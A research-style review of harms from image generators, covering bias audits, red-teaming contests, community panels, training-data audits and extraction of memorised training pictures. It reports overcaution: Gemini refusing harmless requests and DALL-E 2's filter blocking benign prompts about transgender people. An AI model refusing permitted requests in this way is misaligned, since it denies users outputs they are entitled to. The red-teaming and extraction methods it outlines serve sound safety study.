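Most of this amplification came from the captions. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the examples of female mechanics had a gender word in the caption, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Audit prompts have no such word, so Seshadri and colleagues argue that it is fairer to compare them with captions that also lack one. Doing so cut the average amplification to 8.66 points. When they also selected the captions worded most like their prompts, it fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68 points.

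This weakens the charge that the model adds much bias, but it does little to help the people depicted. Users type short prompts, and if most images of female mechanics in the training data are captioned "female mechanic", a user who types "mechanic" will rarely see one. Seshadri and colleagues accept that comparing a model with its data answers a different question from comparing it with the world. They also suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts, which the developer would have to do.

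The objection also has technical gaps. With the closest-matching captions, two of the four prompts still showed more amplification than chance would explain. Seshadri and colleagues also couldn't isolate the effect of the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, because its training data is secret. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral prompts with their masculine and feminine versions in three Stable Diffusion models and traced gender bias to the text encoder.

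*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) measures how the proportion of men and women in generated images of lawyers changes with the sampling settings, which control how the software removes noise. Whoever runs a published model can change these settings, so the deployer would be partly responsible for any bias the settings add. The paper does not estimate the bias of the training data, which it treats as too complex to estimate.

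### Google's correction in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, then paused the feature about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had generated pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini had apparently refused to show white people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive".

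Raghavan, quoted in Businessworld, blamed two mistakes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range is plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

Google had applied something like the equal shares reference in the table above to prompts that called for a different one. A varied mix of people suits "a doctor", but "a German soldier in 1943" already specifies much of the picture. The tuning was meant to help groups that generators tend to leave out, but it failed users who wanted accurate history and users who asked for white people and got nothing. Arguably, it also wronged Black people by showing them as soldiers of a regime that persecuted them.

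Gemini would probably have scored well on an audit based on occupation prompts. Such an audit would have included no historical prompts, and most audits count the images a system produces but not the requests it refuses.

### Audits of newer generators

Commercial systems no longer all produce more men than women. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found more women than men in DALL-E's pictures and noticed that OpenAI was rewriting their prompts. Two Stable Diffusion models still favoured men. The study was small, but it suggests that a deployer can reverse a bias without retraining the model.

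Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested the January 2026 versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The prompts asked only for "a person", "someone", "an individual" or "a human being", and Balestri ran each one 400 times per model. Google's model produced mostly women and OpenAI's mostly men, but in both models' images, more than 96% of the people looked white. So two years after the Gemini episode, a Google generator showed almost only white people unless users asked for someone else. Outsiders can't tell whether Google had dropped its earlier correction or confined it to other prompts.

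Openly released models haven't improved steadily. Gupta and Brown generated 2,000 images with each of four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 77% of the pictures from the first two, 81% from the third (SDXL) and 70% from the fourth. Even for ten occupations that women have historically dominated, 58% of all the pictures showed men. Women appeared in 31% of SDXL's pictures of hair stylists, although they make up 92% of the profession.

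Those results conflict with two others. Bianchi and colleagues found that early Stable Diffusion showed nurses and housekeepers only as women, and *BiasIG* (2026) reports that SDXL and several other open models are fairly balanced by sex but poor on racial diversity. The studies used different prompts and labelling software. Gupta and Brown had one person check 50 of their 8,000 images, and that person agreed with the software on 48. Their ranking of the four generations is probably more reliable than any single percentage, because they used the same prompts and software throughout. Their test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 covered only 100 images and found somewhat fewer men.

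Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied how generators depict each group instead of how often in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026). Most of their prompts named the group, as in "a Nigerian female doctor", and none mentioned looks. They used software to score the attractiveness of 51,300 faces from 27 systems, including recent ones such as GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. Faces prompted as white scored higher on average than faces prompted as Black or Nigerian in every system and on both main measures.

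The scoring software might be biased towards white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran it on photographs of real people. On one measure, the difference between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated images, so the software's bias can't explain all of the difference in the generated images.

They also had people rate some of the faces. The attractiveness gap between Midjourney's faces and real ones more than halved from version 6 to version 8 according to the software, but grew according to the human raters. An auditor who relied on software alone would have reported an improvement that people didn't see.

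Counting men and women would not have detected this kind of bias, because a generator could show Nigerian women in the right proportion of its images and still consistently make them less attractive than white women.

### Prompts in other languages and dialects

Nearly all of these audits used standard English prompts, so they could not detect the dialect bias in Bird and colleagues' list. Early Stable Diffusion models were trained on the English-language part of LAION-5B, which puts users who write in other languages at a disadvantage. In *BAFIS* (2026), Klassert, Ulges and Fu compared five models, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3, and included bias from the prompt's language in the comparison.

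An audit can test for exclusion of this kind by asking for the same thing in two ways. Many speakers of Indian English call an aubergine a brinjal. Suppose a system draws the vegetable correctly in 90 of 100 pictures for "aubergine" and in 60 of 100 for "brinjal". The gap is 30 points. Both shares now come from samples, so the margin combines their errors:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.11

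or 11 points. The reference in this case is the service that other customers get for the same money, which makes the harm allocative. It's also easier to agree on than the right share of women among engineers, because nobody benefits from a picture of the wrong vegetable.

The dialect of a prompt could also affect how the people in the picture are shown. Alvero and colleagues cite research by Valentin Hofmann and others showing that language models judge speakers of African American English less favourably, including about their employment. Many image services now pass prompts through a language model first, so a similar prejudice might carry over into the pictures. An auditor could check by sending the same request in both dialects and comparing the clothes, houses and jobs that appear.

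### From pictures to people

Images generated for an audit are rarely used outside it, whereas real users reject pictures, ask for changes and decide where to put the result. A skewed set of a hundred images of engineers does little harm if nobody publishes it, but a single picture on a national recruitment poster might do a lot. Audits don't record how people use images, so they can show what a system tends to produce but not how many people see it or what they do afterwards.

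In a hiring experiment, Alvero and colleagues asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Some participants saw profiles with generated faces mixed in among the real candidates, and others saw only ordinary photographs of real people. The first group put 72.5% of the real candidates through to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the second group, although the candidates and their written qualifications were the same. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect.

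The real candidates are affected parties, and the experiment links a harm of depiction to a lost opportunity, which counting faces can't do. However, Alvero and colleagues deliberately chose very attractive generated faces, tested only one job in one session, and offered nobody real work. Typical generated pictures might have a smaller effect or none.

Researchers have to ask the people depicted whether they feel harmed, because the standard measures don't show this. Klassert and colleagues collected users' opinions of bias in generated images alongside those measures, and the two only partly matched.

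## Asking different people what counts as harm

People disagree about which pictures are harmful, so the mismatch between bias scores and users' opinions raises the question of whose opinions a developer should collect. Since 2023, researchers have collected opinions from both large, deliberately mixed panels and small groups from the communities shown in the pictures.

### A contest to find harmful pictures

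In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2024) describe a public contest in red teaming, which means deliberately searching for a system's harmful failures to report them. They wanted harmless-looking prompts that led to harmful pictures, because an ordinary user might stumble on one. Contestants typed a prompt, looked at up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and chose a harmful one. They then labeled it as sexual imagery, violence, stereotypes, or hate and harassment, or wrote in their own category.

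In the first round, 214 people tried the site and 88 submitted something. Judging by site visits, about 57% came from North America and almost none from Africa. The prizes were a place on a leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop, which mostly attract academics. Fourteen professional raters trained in safety work then checked the submissions, with five raters for each. Quaye and colleagues thought it would be unethical to make contestants check one another's disturbing pictures, but they admit the professionals were probably less diverse than the contestants.

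### Thirty groups of raters

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, showed 1,000 of the contest's prompts, each with its picture, to a much more varied panel. They call the resulting dataset DIVE. Of the 1,000 pairs, 450 concerned bias, 300 sexual content and 250 violence. The panel had 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups (Black women aged 18 to 27, for example). Each person judged about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 judgements.

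Raters scored every pair twice from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found it themselves and once for how harmful other people would find it. If a woman and a man of the same age band and ethnic group are drawn at random, judging pictures on the same topic, the woman's score for how harmful she found the pair herself is higher with probability 0.55, counting each tie as half. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference between women and men.

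| Who gives the higher score | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| A woman rather than a man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| A Black rater rather than a White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| A rater aged 18–27 rather than one aged 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but none is large. The age difference is so small that it hardly matters in practice.

The gaps narrow for harm to others. Black raters averaged 1.20 for harm to themselves and 1.35 for harm to others, while White raters averaged 0.77 and 1.15. White raters seem to have recognised that some pictures would hurt other people but not themselves. A developer who asks only whether a picture might offend people would therefore get more uniform answers but learn less about who is hurt.

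Rastogi and colleagues also measured whether the members of a group see harm alike, using a group association index:

index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

Both kinds of agreement use a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose nurses agree with one another at 0.30 and with everyone else at 0.20. Their index is the first figure divided by the second, or 1.5, so nurses share a view that outsiders don't. If both figures were 0.30, the index would be 1, and knowing that someone is a nurse wouldn't help us predict their opinion.

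In DIVE, Black raters aged 18 to 27 had the highest index, at 0.326 ÷ 0.235 ≈ 1.39. Women as a whole scored only 1.04, while South Asian women scored 1.15 and White women 1.14. With so many groups, some values would be high by chance. After a correction for this, only Black raters as a whole and the two younger age bands of Black raters still stood out. East Asian raters aged 44 or over scored 0.83, which means they agreed with outsiders more than with one another.

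The index can also make a group seem more united than it is. The highest agreement that Rastogi and colleagues report for any combination is 0.326, which is still low. Agreement across the whole panel was 0.24.

### Where the panel and the trained raters differed

The contest's professional raters had judged the same pairs according to a safety policy and, by majority vote, called 24% unsafe. Two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, flagged 34% and 25%. The professionals and both classifiers all passed 68% of the pairs about bias (307 of 450), compared with 38% of the sexual pairs and 35% of the violent ones.

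The mixed panel saw more harm in the pictures about bias. Rastogi and colleagues used the panel's most common score as the reference and found that the professionals and both classifiers missed a high share of the biased pairs. The professionals and LlavaGuard did better on sexual and violent pictures, where applying a written policy probably requires less knowledge of a particular culture.

A company usually can't afford 32 judgements per picture. Rastogi and colleagues note that safety tests often average the scores of three to five raters, so they simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. A panel of South Asian, Latino or Black raters was likely to flag 24 to 28 biased pairs that the other panel passed, or about 6% of the pairs about bias. That is enough to matter to a company that generates millions of pictures a day.

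Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured pairs that had split opinion in the contest, which complicates the comparison with the professionals. Contestants had called all 1,000 pairs unsafe, but for 366 of them none of the five professionals had agreed, and for another 228 only one had. By the same majority vote, about 53% of the pairs in the full contest collection are unsafe, compared with 24% of these 1,000. DIVE therefore shows what kinds of harm trained raters overlook, but not how often they overlook harm in ordinary work. Rastogi and colleagues also didn't record the professionals' age, gender or ethnicity, so the difference could come from their training or from their backgrounds.

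### Red teaming in Ghana, Nigeria and India

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, tried to reach people the contest had missed. They worked with universities in Cape Coast, Ghana; Kano, Nigeria; and two Indian cities, Mangalore in Karnataka and Phagwara in Punjab. They deliberately avoided India's biggest cities. Students attended workshops on AI safety and then searched for failures over 12 weeks, using an interface modelled on the contest's. Lecturers supervised them and checked their submissions.

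| | Adversarial Nibbler | PLACES |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-image pairs | 3,025 | 26,139 |
| People who submitted | 104 | 524 |
| Where they were | Mostly North America | Nigeria 183, Karnataka 140, Punjab 120, Ghana 81 |
| Languages in the prompts | 21 | 25 to 55 in each region |
| Prompts with a culture-specific term | 74% | 58% |
| Who checked the submissions | Professional raters | University lecturers |

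(The comparison covers more contestants than the 88 in the first round. The figure of 524 is probably too low, because 58% of the Karnataka records have no submitter's name attached.)

Only 83 prompts appear in both collections. Surprisingly, the contest had the higher share of culture-specific terms, even though PLACES was designed to collect them. But the contest's references leaned heavily towards art, while the students wrote more about food, places, rituals and social life. Much of the contest's distinctive material also came from one contestant, which shows how easily a single person can skew an open challenge.

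The research team also influenced PLACES by giving lecturers weekly feedback on the prompts and sending them monthly examples of submissions to encourage or discourage. The share of each harm in the collection depends partly on this coaching, so we can't use it to rank what people in Ghana or Punjab worry about most.

### Harms with no category

PLACES used the contest's four categories of harm, again with a space for anything else. Students added written comments to about 15% of the pairs. Rastogi and colleagues used a language model to group the comments, and then two researchers coded the groups by hand. They left Nigeria out of this analysis because students there had commented on only 0.3% of their pairs.

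Many comments were about pictures that broke a local norm. Some pictures broke religious norms, and students reported a Hindu man eating beef in front of an elephant-headed god, a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple in Amritsar, and people walking into a temple in sandals. Others went against law or manners, such as one of an Indian flag used as a sofa cover. One student in Karnataka asked for children greeting their elders with respect and expected to see a child touching an elder's feet, but got a child shaking an old person's hand. In Ghana, students objected to a picture of Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which is taboo.

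An even more common complaint was that the system had replaced something local with something generic or Western. One image showed Saraswati, a Hindu goddess who plays a stringed instrument called the veena, holding a guitar. A student in Ghana asked for a surgeon from the Ewe people and got a white man operating on a sheep.

A developer needs to treat these two kinds of complaint differently. The picture of the surgeon is wrong. It didn't show what the user asked for and it left out Ewe people, and better training data would help with both problems. By contrast, a system that draws people entering a temple in sandals may be doing what the user requested. If the deployer blocks that picture, it also blocks a teacher who wants to show visitors what to avoid. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a system should respond when local norms and its safety policy differ.

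Existing filters weren't built to detect these kinds of harm. ShieldGemma 2, which the researchers had also compared with the DIVE panel, passed 55.5% of the pictures that students had reported. It checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so it wouldn't flag a guitar.

### The cost to the people who look

Red teaming exposes participants to harmful images. The organisers of PLACES warned students about this, let them withdraw at any time and gave them a list of mental health resources. In Punjab they also paid for access to a counsellor, which about 39% of the students there used.

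The figure suggests that a list of web links would have left much of the need unmet. It doesn't show how many of these people the pictures had harmed, since some may have come for other reasons. Bird and colleagues cite no evidence in their row on moderation before release, but the figure is at least indirect evidence that viewing harmful pictures can be hard on people, even when they volunteer and can stop whenever they like.

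### What particular communities asked for

A panel can judge only the pictures that researchers show it. Just ten prompts in DIVE contain a term related to disability, and none mentions non-binary people. Researchers have filled some of these gaps with smaller studies, in which they also ask people what they would like to see instead.

*Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023) combined an audit with a survey and interviews about non-cisgender people, including transgender and non-binary people. Six annotators labelled 984 pictures from three early generators. Nudity appeared in 12% of the pictures for prompts with the word "trans", significantly more than for plain words like "woman". Pictures of people who are Two-Spirit, an identity among some Indigenous North Americans, were the least realistic and often showed approximations of traditional dress.

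The filters also caused harm. DALL-E 2 refused some requests for a smiling transgender person stroking a dog but accepted the same request for a man or a woman. Ungless and colleagues suspect that the word "stroking" next to a word for trans status set off the filter.

They then asked 35 non-cisgender people to rate seven ways of handling such prompts. Five were quick fixes, such as ignoring the identity term, adding a small flag to an otherwise ordinary picture, or attaching a warning. Most respondents disliked all five, although a minority found a warning acceptable. In interviews, people worried that warnings would make their community seem offensive and that the other fixes would make it disappear. By far the most popular option was to train the model on more pictures of non-cisgender people. But some respondents feared that a labelled collection of such pictures could endanger the people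 in it, so a remedy that would help affected parties could create a new risk for data subjects.

Audits could have measured the nudity without talking to anyone, but they would not have shown that respondents did not want the obvious fixes. A developer who saw only the 12% figure might well have added the kind of filter that respondents rejected.

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants suggested prompts in a survey after the first session and discussed the resulting images in the second. When the prompt was *Heer Ranjha*, a Punjabi story about two rural lovers, one system produced a lone man dressed like a king. Prompts about daily life in Peshawar produced images of dusty streets that lacked the markets and old woodwork a Pakistani participant would have wanted.

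Participants also noticed a hierarchy within the region. Pictures of "South Asian" families looked Indian to Pakistanis and Bangladeshis, and pictures of Indian dancers mostly showed upper-caste traditions. A Dalit academic, whose group the caste system ranks lowest, felt the pictures reduced Dalit life to dirt and hardship. She wanted them to include songs, dances and celebrations. An audit that compared "Western" with "South Asian" pictures would have missed most of these distinctions.

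Disabled people have described a similar narrowing. In eight focus groups for *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024), 25 people with disabilities found that generators kept returning to a few reductive types. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) tested the complaint on a larger scale and found a wheelchair in nearly 100% of the pictures for "a person with a disability". Even so, *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes disability as underexplored in research on image generators compared with work on language and computer vision.

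It's hard to say what a better picture of disabled people would look like. Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, found that participants wanted the people in the pictures to "look" disabled, and that this sometimes led back to stereotypes. Someone with a chronic illness may look like anyone else. If the picture shows no sign of the illness, viewers won't know that it depicts someone who is ill, but the most recognisable sign is often a stereotype.

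### Are demographic groups a good guide to experience?

DIVE assumes that age, gender and ethnicity can stand in for lived experience. Its results give some reason to doubt this. If a Black rater gives a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57, ethnicity helps very little in predicting a rater's score. Most of the disagreement is between people in the same group.

The groups are also crude. Rastogi and colleagues' "East Asian" group combined a survey company's East Asian and Middle Eastern categories, and their "South Asian" group combined its South Asian and Southeast Asian ones. Combining these categories may be one reason the older East Asian group agreed so little. All the raters lived in the United States or Britain, so a South Asian rater in DIVE might have little in common with a student in Phagwara.

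Rastogi and colleagues accept that demographic groups are only a proxy, and suggest that later studies could also describe raters by their values or in their own words. They argue that the proxy still captures some differences between raters, because narrower groups often agreed more than broad ones, and small panels from different groups passed and failed different pictures. A characteristic can shift the average of many answers even if it barely helps predict one person's answer.

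That seems a good enough reason to recruit a mixed panel, but not to treat a group's average as the opinion of its members. Replacing raters with a language model calls for the same caution. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small model to answer as a member of a particular group, its scores had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the real raters' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the instruction, the correlation was 0.02. A larger model might do better, but a developer would still need real people's answers to check it.

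### Can a few recruits speak for a community?

Researchers tend to recruit the people who are easiest to reach. All the participants in PLACES were university students, and their training materials were in English. In the survey by Ungless and colleagues, 30 of the 35 respondents were white and all had some familiarity with AI. Nobody was paid, and none of the four interviewees was a transgender woman. Qadri and colleagues paid their participants the local equivalent of $300, but required English and think their sample may have leaned towards the urban upper class.

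Participants in the South Asian study complained that generators use a privileged minority to represent everyone else. A focus group can repeat that mistake. The Dalit academic could describe customs that the others might have overlooked, but other Dalits had not chosen her to decide how generators should depict them.

It helps to separate what participants know from their authority to speak for others. Anyone can check a participant's point that *Heer Ranjha* is about a couple, so it doesn't matter how many people she represents. But if she says that a picture should never be made, she is making a claim on behalf of others, and the size and mix of the sample matter a great deal. Most findings of the small studies are points of knowledge that can be checked. Qadri and colleagues caution that their work is not a systematic evaluation of any model.

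People within a community also disagree about what is harmful. Students in India reported a picture of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad as harmful. Other people in Hyderabad, including some Muslims and Christians, might find it charming. If a deployer blocked every picture that any participant found offensive, religious minorities and people who mix traditions could be among the first to disappear from the generated images.

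Even if developers consult no one, somebody still decides what counts as harm when writing the safety policy, and the results for professionals and classifiers in DIVE show what a policy can overlook. A student in Kano has only a weak claim to speak for Nigeria, but it is stronger than that of an employee in California.

### Does consultation change anything?

A company can consult people about harm without acting on what they say. DIVE and PLACES both produced public datasets, but neither paper reports that Google, which employs many of the researchers, changed a model as a result. Qadri and colleagues, who also work at Google, call their study "community-centered rather than participatory" because the researchers decided which pictures people saw. None of the participants in these studies could delay a release or insist on a remedy. They gave their time, sometimes without pay, and some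 of them looked at distressing pictures.

The best reply comes from disability research at Microsoft, which turned consultation into rules that software can apply. In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) aimed to involve disabled people in defining how generators should depict them. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) built on that project with guidelines for depicting two groups, people who are blind or have low vision and people with dwarfism. Disability experts drafted lists of harms, and two advocacy organisations helped check and refine them. The listed harms include showing blind people with their eyes needlessly covered and drawing adults with dwarfism as children or fantasy characters.

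Xu and colleagues then generated 1,200 pictures for each group from prompts that community members had written about everyday life. General-purpose detectors had classified all the pictures as safe, but 32.2% of those about blindness and 37.5% of those about dwarfism broke the guidelines.

The researchers also tried to automate the check. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of harmful pictures a detector catches with the share of its flagged pictures that are actually harmful. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.32 for blindness and 0.38 for dwarfism. Giving a model only the guidelines mostly failed, and even the GPT-5 models scored close to 0. Results improved when the researchers gave a model a few labelled examples or turned the guidelines into yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o then reached 0.50 for blindness and 0.78 for dwarfism, compared with about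 0.9 for detectors of more familiar harms.

So consultation can produce something a deployer could use, although Xu and colleagues don't report that anyone has deployed it. The survey by Ungless and colleagues could also help a deployer avoid a fix that makes things worse. Both cases suggest that consultation works better for answering a question somebody is about to act on than as a general request for opinions.

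Asking different people what counts as harm still leaves the developer or deployer in charge. Xu and colleagues ask who should have the authority to change a community's guidelines but don't settle the question. They had experts label the pictures to spare community members from seeing them, but this also gives the experts more influence. At an F1 of 0.50, a filter for pictures of blind people would miss many bad ones, block many good ones, or both. Somebody has to decide which mistake is worse, and a cautious company might prefer to block too much, which would leave blind people with fewer pictures of themselves.

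## Studies of training data and the people in it

The panels and focus groups judged finished pictures. The Porto photographer and the baker have a stake in a system before anyone types a prompt, and that stake may never be visible in a finished picture. To study people in their position, researchers have to examine the training data or try to extract it from a model.

### Auditing a list of five billion links

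Much of what outsiders know about training data comes from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes its collections. One of these, LAION-5B, lists the web addresses and captions of pictures but not the pictures themselves, which developers download separately. So when LAION deletes an entry, the picture stays online and in every copy that developers have already made.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) describes audits of the pictures, web addresses, and captions in training datasets, and of mismatches between pictures and their captions. When a dataset has billions of entries, auditors classify them with software, or look by hand at a sample or at search results.

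Birhane and Prabhu (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined the smaller LAION-400M and found entries with rape, pornography, racist slurs and hostile stereotypes. LAION had filtered its image-caption pairs with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and kept only those that matched well enough. This filter doesn't remove abuse, because an insulting caption may still get a high score.

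*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), by Abeba Birhane and others, tested whether hateful content is less common in a larger collection. They ran a hate speech classifier over the captions of LAION-400M and of LAION-2B-en, which is about five times as large. The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection.

Automatic cleaning can also remove people who should be in the data. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined the CLIP filter in DataComp, a later project for building training sets, and found that the filter discarded entries relating to LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates than other entries.

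### Children and identity documents

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. He mainly matched hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, against databases of known abuse images, so that nobody had to look at the pictures. Other organisations confirmed about 1,000 of the items. LAION withdrew the dataset that month and in August 2024 released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. Hash matching finds only pictures that are already catalogued, so the true number is probably higher.

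Ordinary family photographs in training data can also expose children's identities. In 2024 Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch found 170 pictures of Brazilian children and 190 of Australian children in LAION-5B. Some captions or web addresses gave the child's name, and some pictures came from family blogs that few strangers would have read. Han checked fewer than 0.0001% of the entries, but we can't extrapolate from her counts to the whole dataset because she searched for such pictures rather than sampling at random.

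A random sample does allow an estimate. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Rachel Hong and colleagues examined 0.1% of CommonPool, DataComp's collection of 12.8 billion entries. They found thousands of identity documents, including passports and credit cards, and confirmed more than 800 job applications. If the sample is typical, the whole collection holds about

800 ÷ 0.001 = 800,000

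job applications. CommonPool's makers had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed 102 million of them.

These audits show that the pictures are in the training data, but not that including them has hurt anyone. People who put their CVs online presumably wanted strangers to read them. The complaint is about a use they didn't foresee, and an audit can't measure how many of them would mind.

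### Getting training pictures back out

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes how Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to produce copies of its training pictures, which Bird and colleagues cite as evidence of privacy infringement. Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. A prompt usually gives a different picture each time, but if the model has memorised the training picture, many of the results are nearly identical. The researchers therefore looked for groups of at least ten near-identical results and compared them with the training picture.

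Their automatic test confirmed 94 copies, and checking by hand raised the number to 109:

109 ÷ 350,000 ≈ 0.03%

The rate for a typical training picture must be even lower, since the test used the pictures most likely to be copied. The public argument was about artists, but 58% of the copies were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject.

Duplication explains much of this. Nearly 30% of the entries in LAION-2B-en, or about 700 million, are duplicates. A portrait that appears once on a photographer's website is fairly safe, unlike a publicity photograph that hundreds of sites have copied. But Carlini and colleagues also tried to extract 500 of the most unusual pictures in the training data of Google's Imagen and recovered three, each of which appeared only once.

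Later research helps to explain why copying is rare. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Tony Bonnaire and colleagues found that a model learns to make good pictures after a roughly fixed amount of training, but the time before it begins to memorise grows in proportion to the number of training pictures. With a large enough collection, the developer will usually stop training well before memorisation begins. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) concludes that typical pictures are most at risk of being memorised, which seems to conflict with the three odd ones from Imagen.

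The same reasoning suggests that fine-tuning is riskier, because fine-tuning datasets are small. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method that recovered about 20% of the fine-tuning images in most tests and also worked on models people had posted online.

Deployers have some defences. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that software can often recognise a memorised prompt at the first step of generation, because the prompt has an unusually large effect on the model's prediction. *Broken Memories* (2026) proposes another way to detect and reduce memorisation. But checks during generation no longer protect anyone once the model's weights are public.

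### How unsafe training pictures affect the output

Even if a model never copies an unsafe picture, it might learn from it. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested this by training the same model several times on collections that differed in their share of unsafe pictures and in size. The share, which they call the dose, is

p = U ÷ N

where U is the number of pictures that a safety classifier flagged and N is the size of the collection. They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts designed to produce unsafe pictures. These are the results for the four largest collections, of roughly 8 million pictures each:

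| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

On harmless prompts, every model produced only about 1% unsafe pictures, so the extra risk comes from users who seek unsafe pictures. A model trained on no flagged pictures already reached 16.6%, so the flagged pictures account for only about 4 of the 20.6 points in the second row. Friedrich and colleagues overstate the effect of the data when they call that row a 17-fold amplification because 20.6 is about 17 times 1.2.

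The 16.6% rate is itself surprising. Deleting every picture that any of four classifiers flagged lowered it only to 13.6%, and switching to a text encoder built for safety brought it to 9.6%. The model can apparently combine harmless things it has learned into something harmful. Fine-tuning the cleanest model on entirely safe photographs raised its rate by 8.7 points, so a hobbyist with innocent aims could undo part of the developer's work.

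The share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the collection held 8 million pictures, and 26.2% when it held 1 million. A developer could therefore make a model safer by adding millions of harmless pictures without removing the unsafe ones. That would help the people who see the output, but a woman whose stolen nude photograph was among the 96,000 would still have it in the training data.

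Friedrich and colleagues couldn't have studied her interests anyway, because their main collections consisted of pictures made by other generators. When they trained a model on 1.5 million real web pictures with the flagged ones removed, 23.1% of its output was unsafe, so the exact figures depend on the collection.

### When the uploader agrees and the person pictured doesn't

Bird and colleagues point to conflicting consent, where people connected with the same picture want different things. Suppose a father posts a photograph of his daughter's birthday party and is happy for anyone to use it. The parents of the six other children in the picture may feel differently, and so may his daughter in ten years. If an opt-out system gives the choice to the owner of the web page, only the father can decide.

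Sex workers often have the same problem, but with a company instead of a father. A performer may have agreed to a film for paying adults, and the studio that made it usually owns the rights. If the studio licenses its archive for training, she has no say and gets nothing unless her contract provides for it. If a crawler takes the pictures without a license, neither she nor the studio is paid.

Bird and colleagues argue that the debate about explicit training data concentrates on the people who might see it and overlooks the people in it. The audits have the same slant. When a classifier marks a performer's picture as pornography, the auditor counts it as contamination. The performer may want it deleted, but researchers, who have repeatedly surveyed artists, seem to have done little to find out what performers want.

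### What artists can refuse

Most opt-out systems make artists responsible for opting out. Enze Liu, Elisa Luo and colleagues surveyed about 200 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025). Nearly 80% had tried to keep their work out of training sets, for example by posting less of it, but more than 60% didn't know about robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. Many of them couldn't have used it anyway, because more than three quarters of the artists' websites the researchers checked ran on hosting services, and most of those services didn't let customers edit the file.

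Crawlers can also ignore an opt-out request. Even when a developer honours it, the request affects only future training, and copies that fans have reposted elsewhere stay available. By March 2023, artists and platforms had used a service called Spawning to withdraw about 80 million pictures from the training of an upcoming version of Stable Diffusion, but this did not change the versions already released.

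Some artists run their pictures through Glaze, a program that makes small changes meant to disrupt models fine-tuned on the pictures. Robert Hönig and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple processing, such as enlarging the picture with standard software, removes much of the protection.

Imitation of style is harder to measure than copying, because the output can't be matched to a single original picture. In 2024, Mazda Moayeri and colleagues tried to measure it by training software to recognise 372 artists from their work, then testing it on pictures generated "in the style of" each artist. They found that simple prompts put about 20% of the artists at risk of having their style imitated. Most of the 372 were famous painters, many of them long dead, so the figure may not hold for a living illustrator. A model fine-tuned on her work would also imitate her style far better than one prompted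 with her name.

### What artists have lost

The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in early 2024, and 26% of the illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Britain's Association of Photographers reported in early 2025 that 58% of its members had lost commissions to generative AI, up from 30% a few months before.

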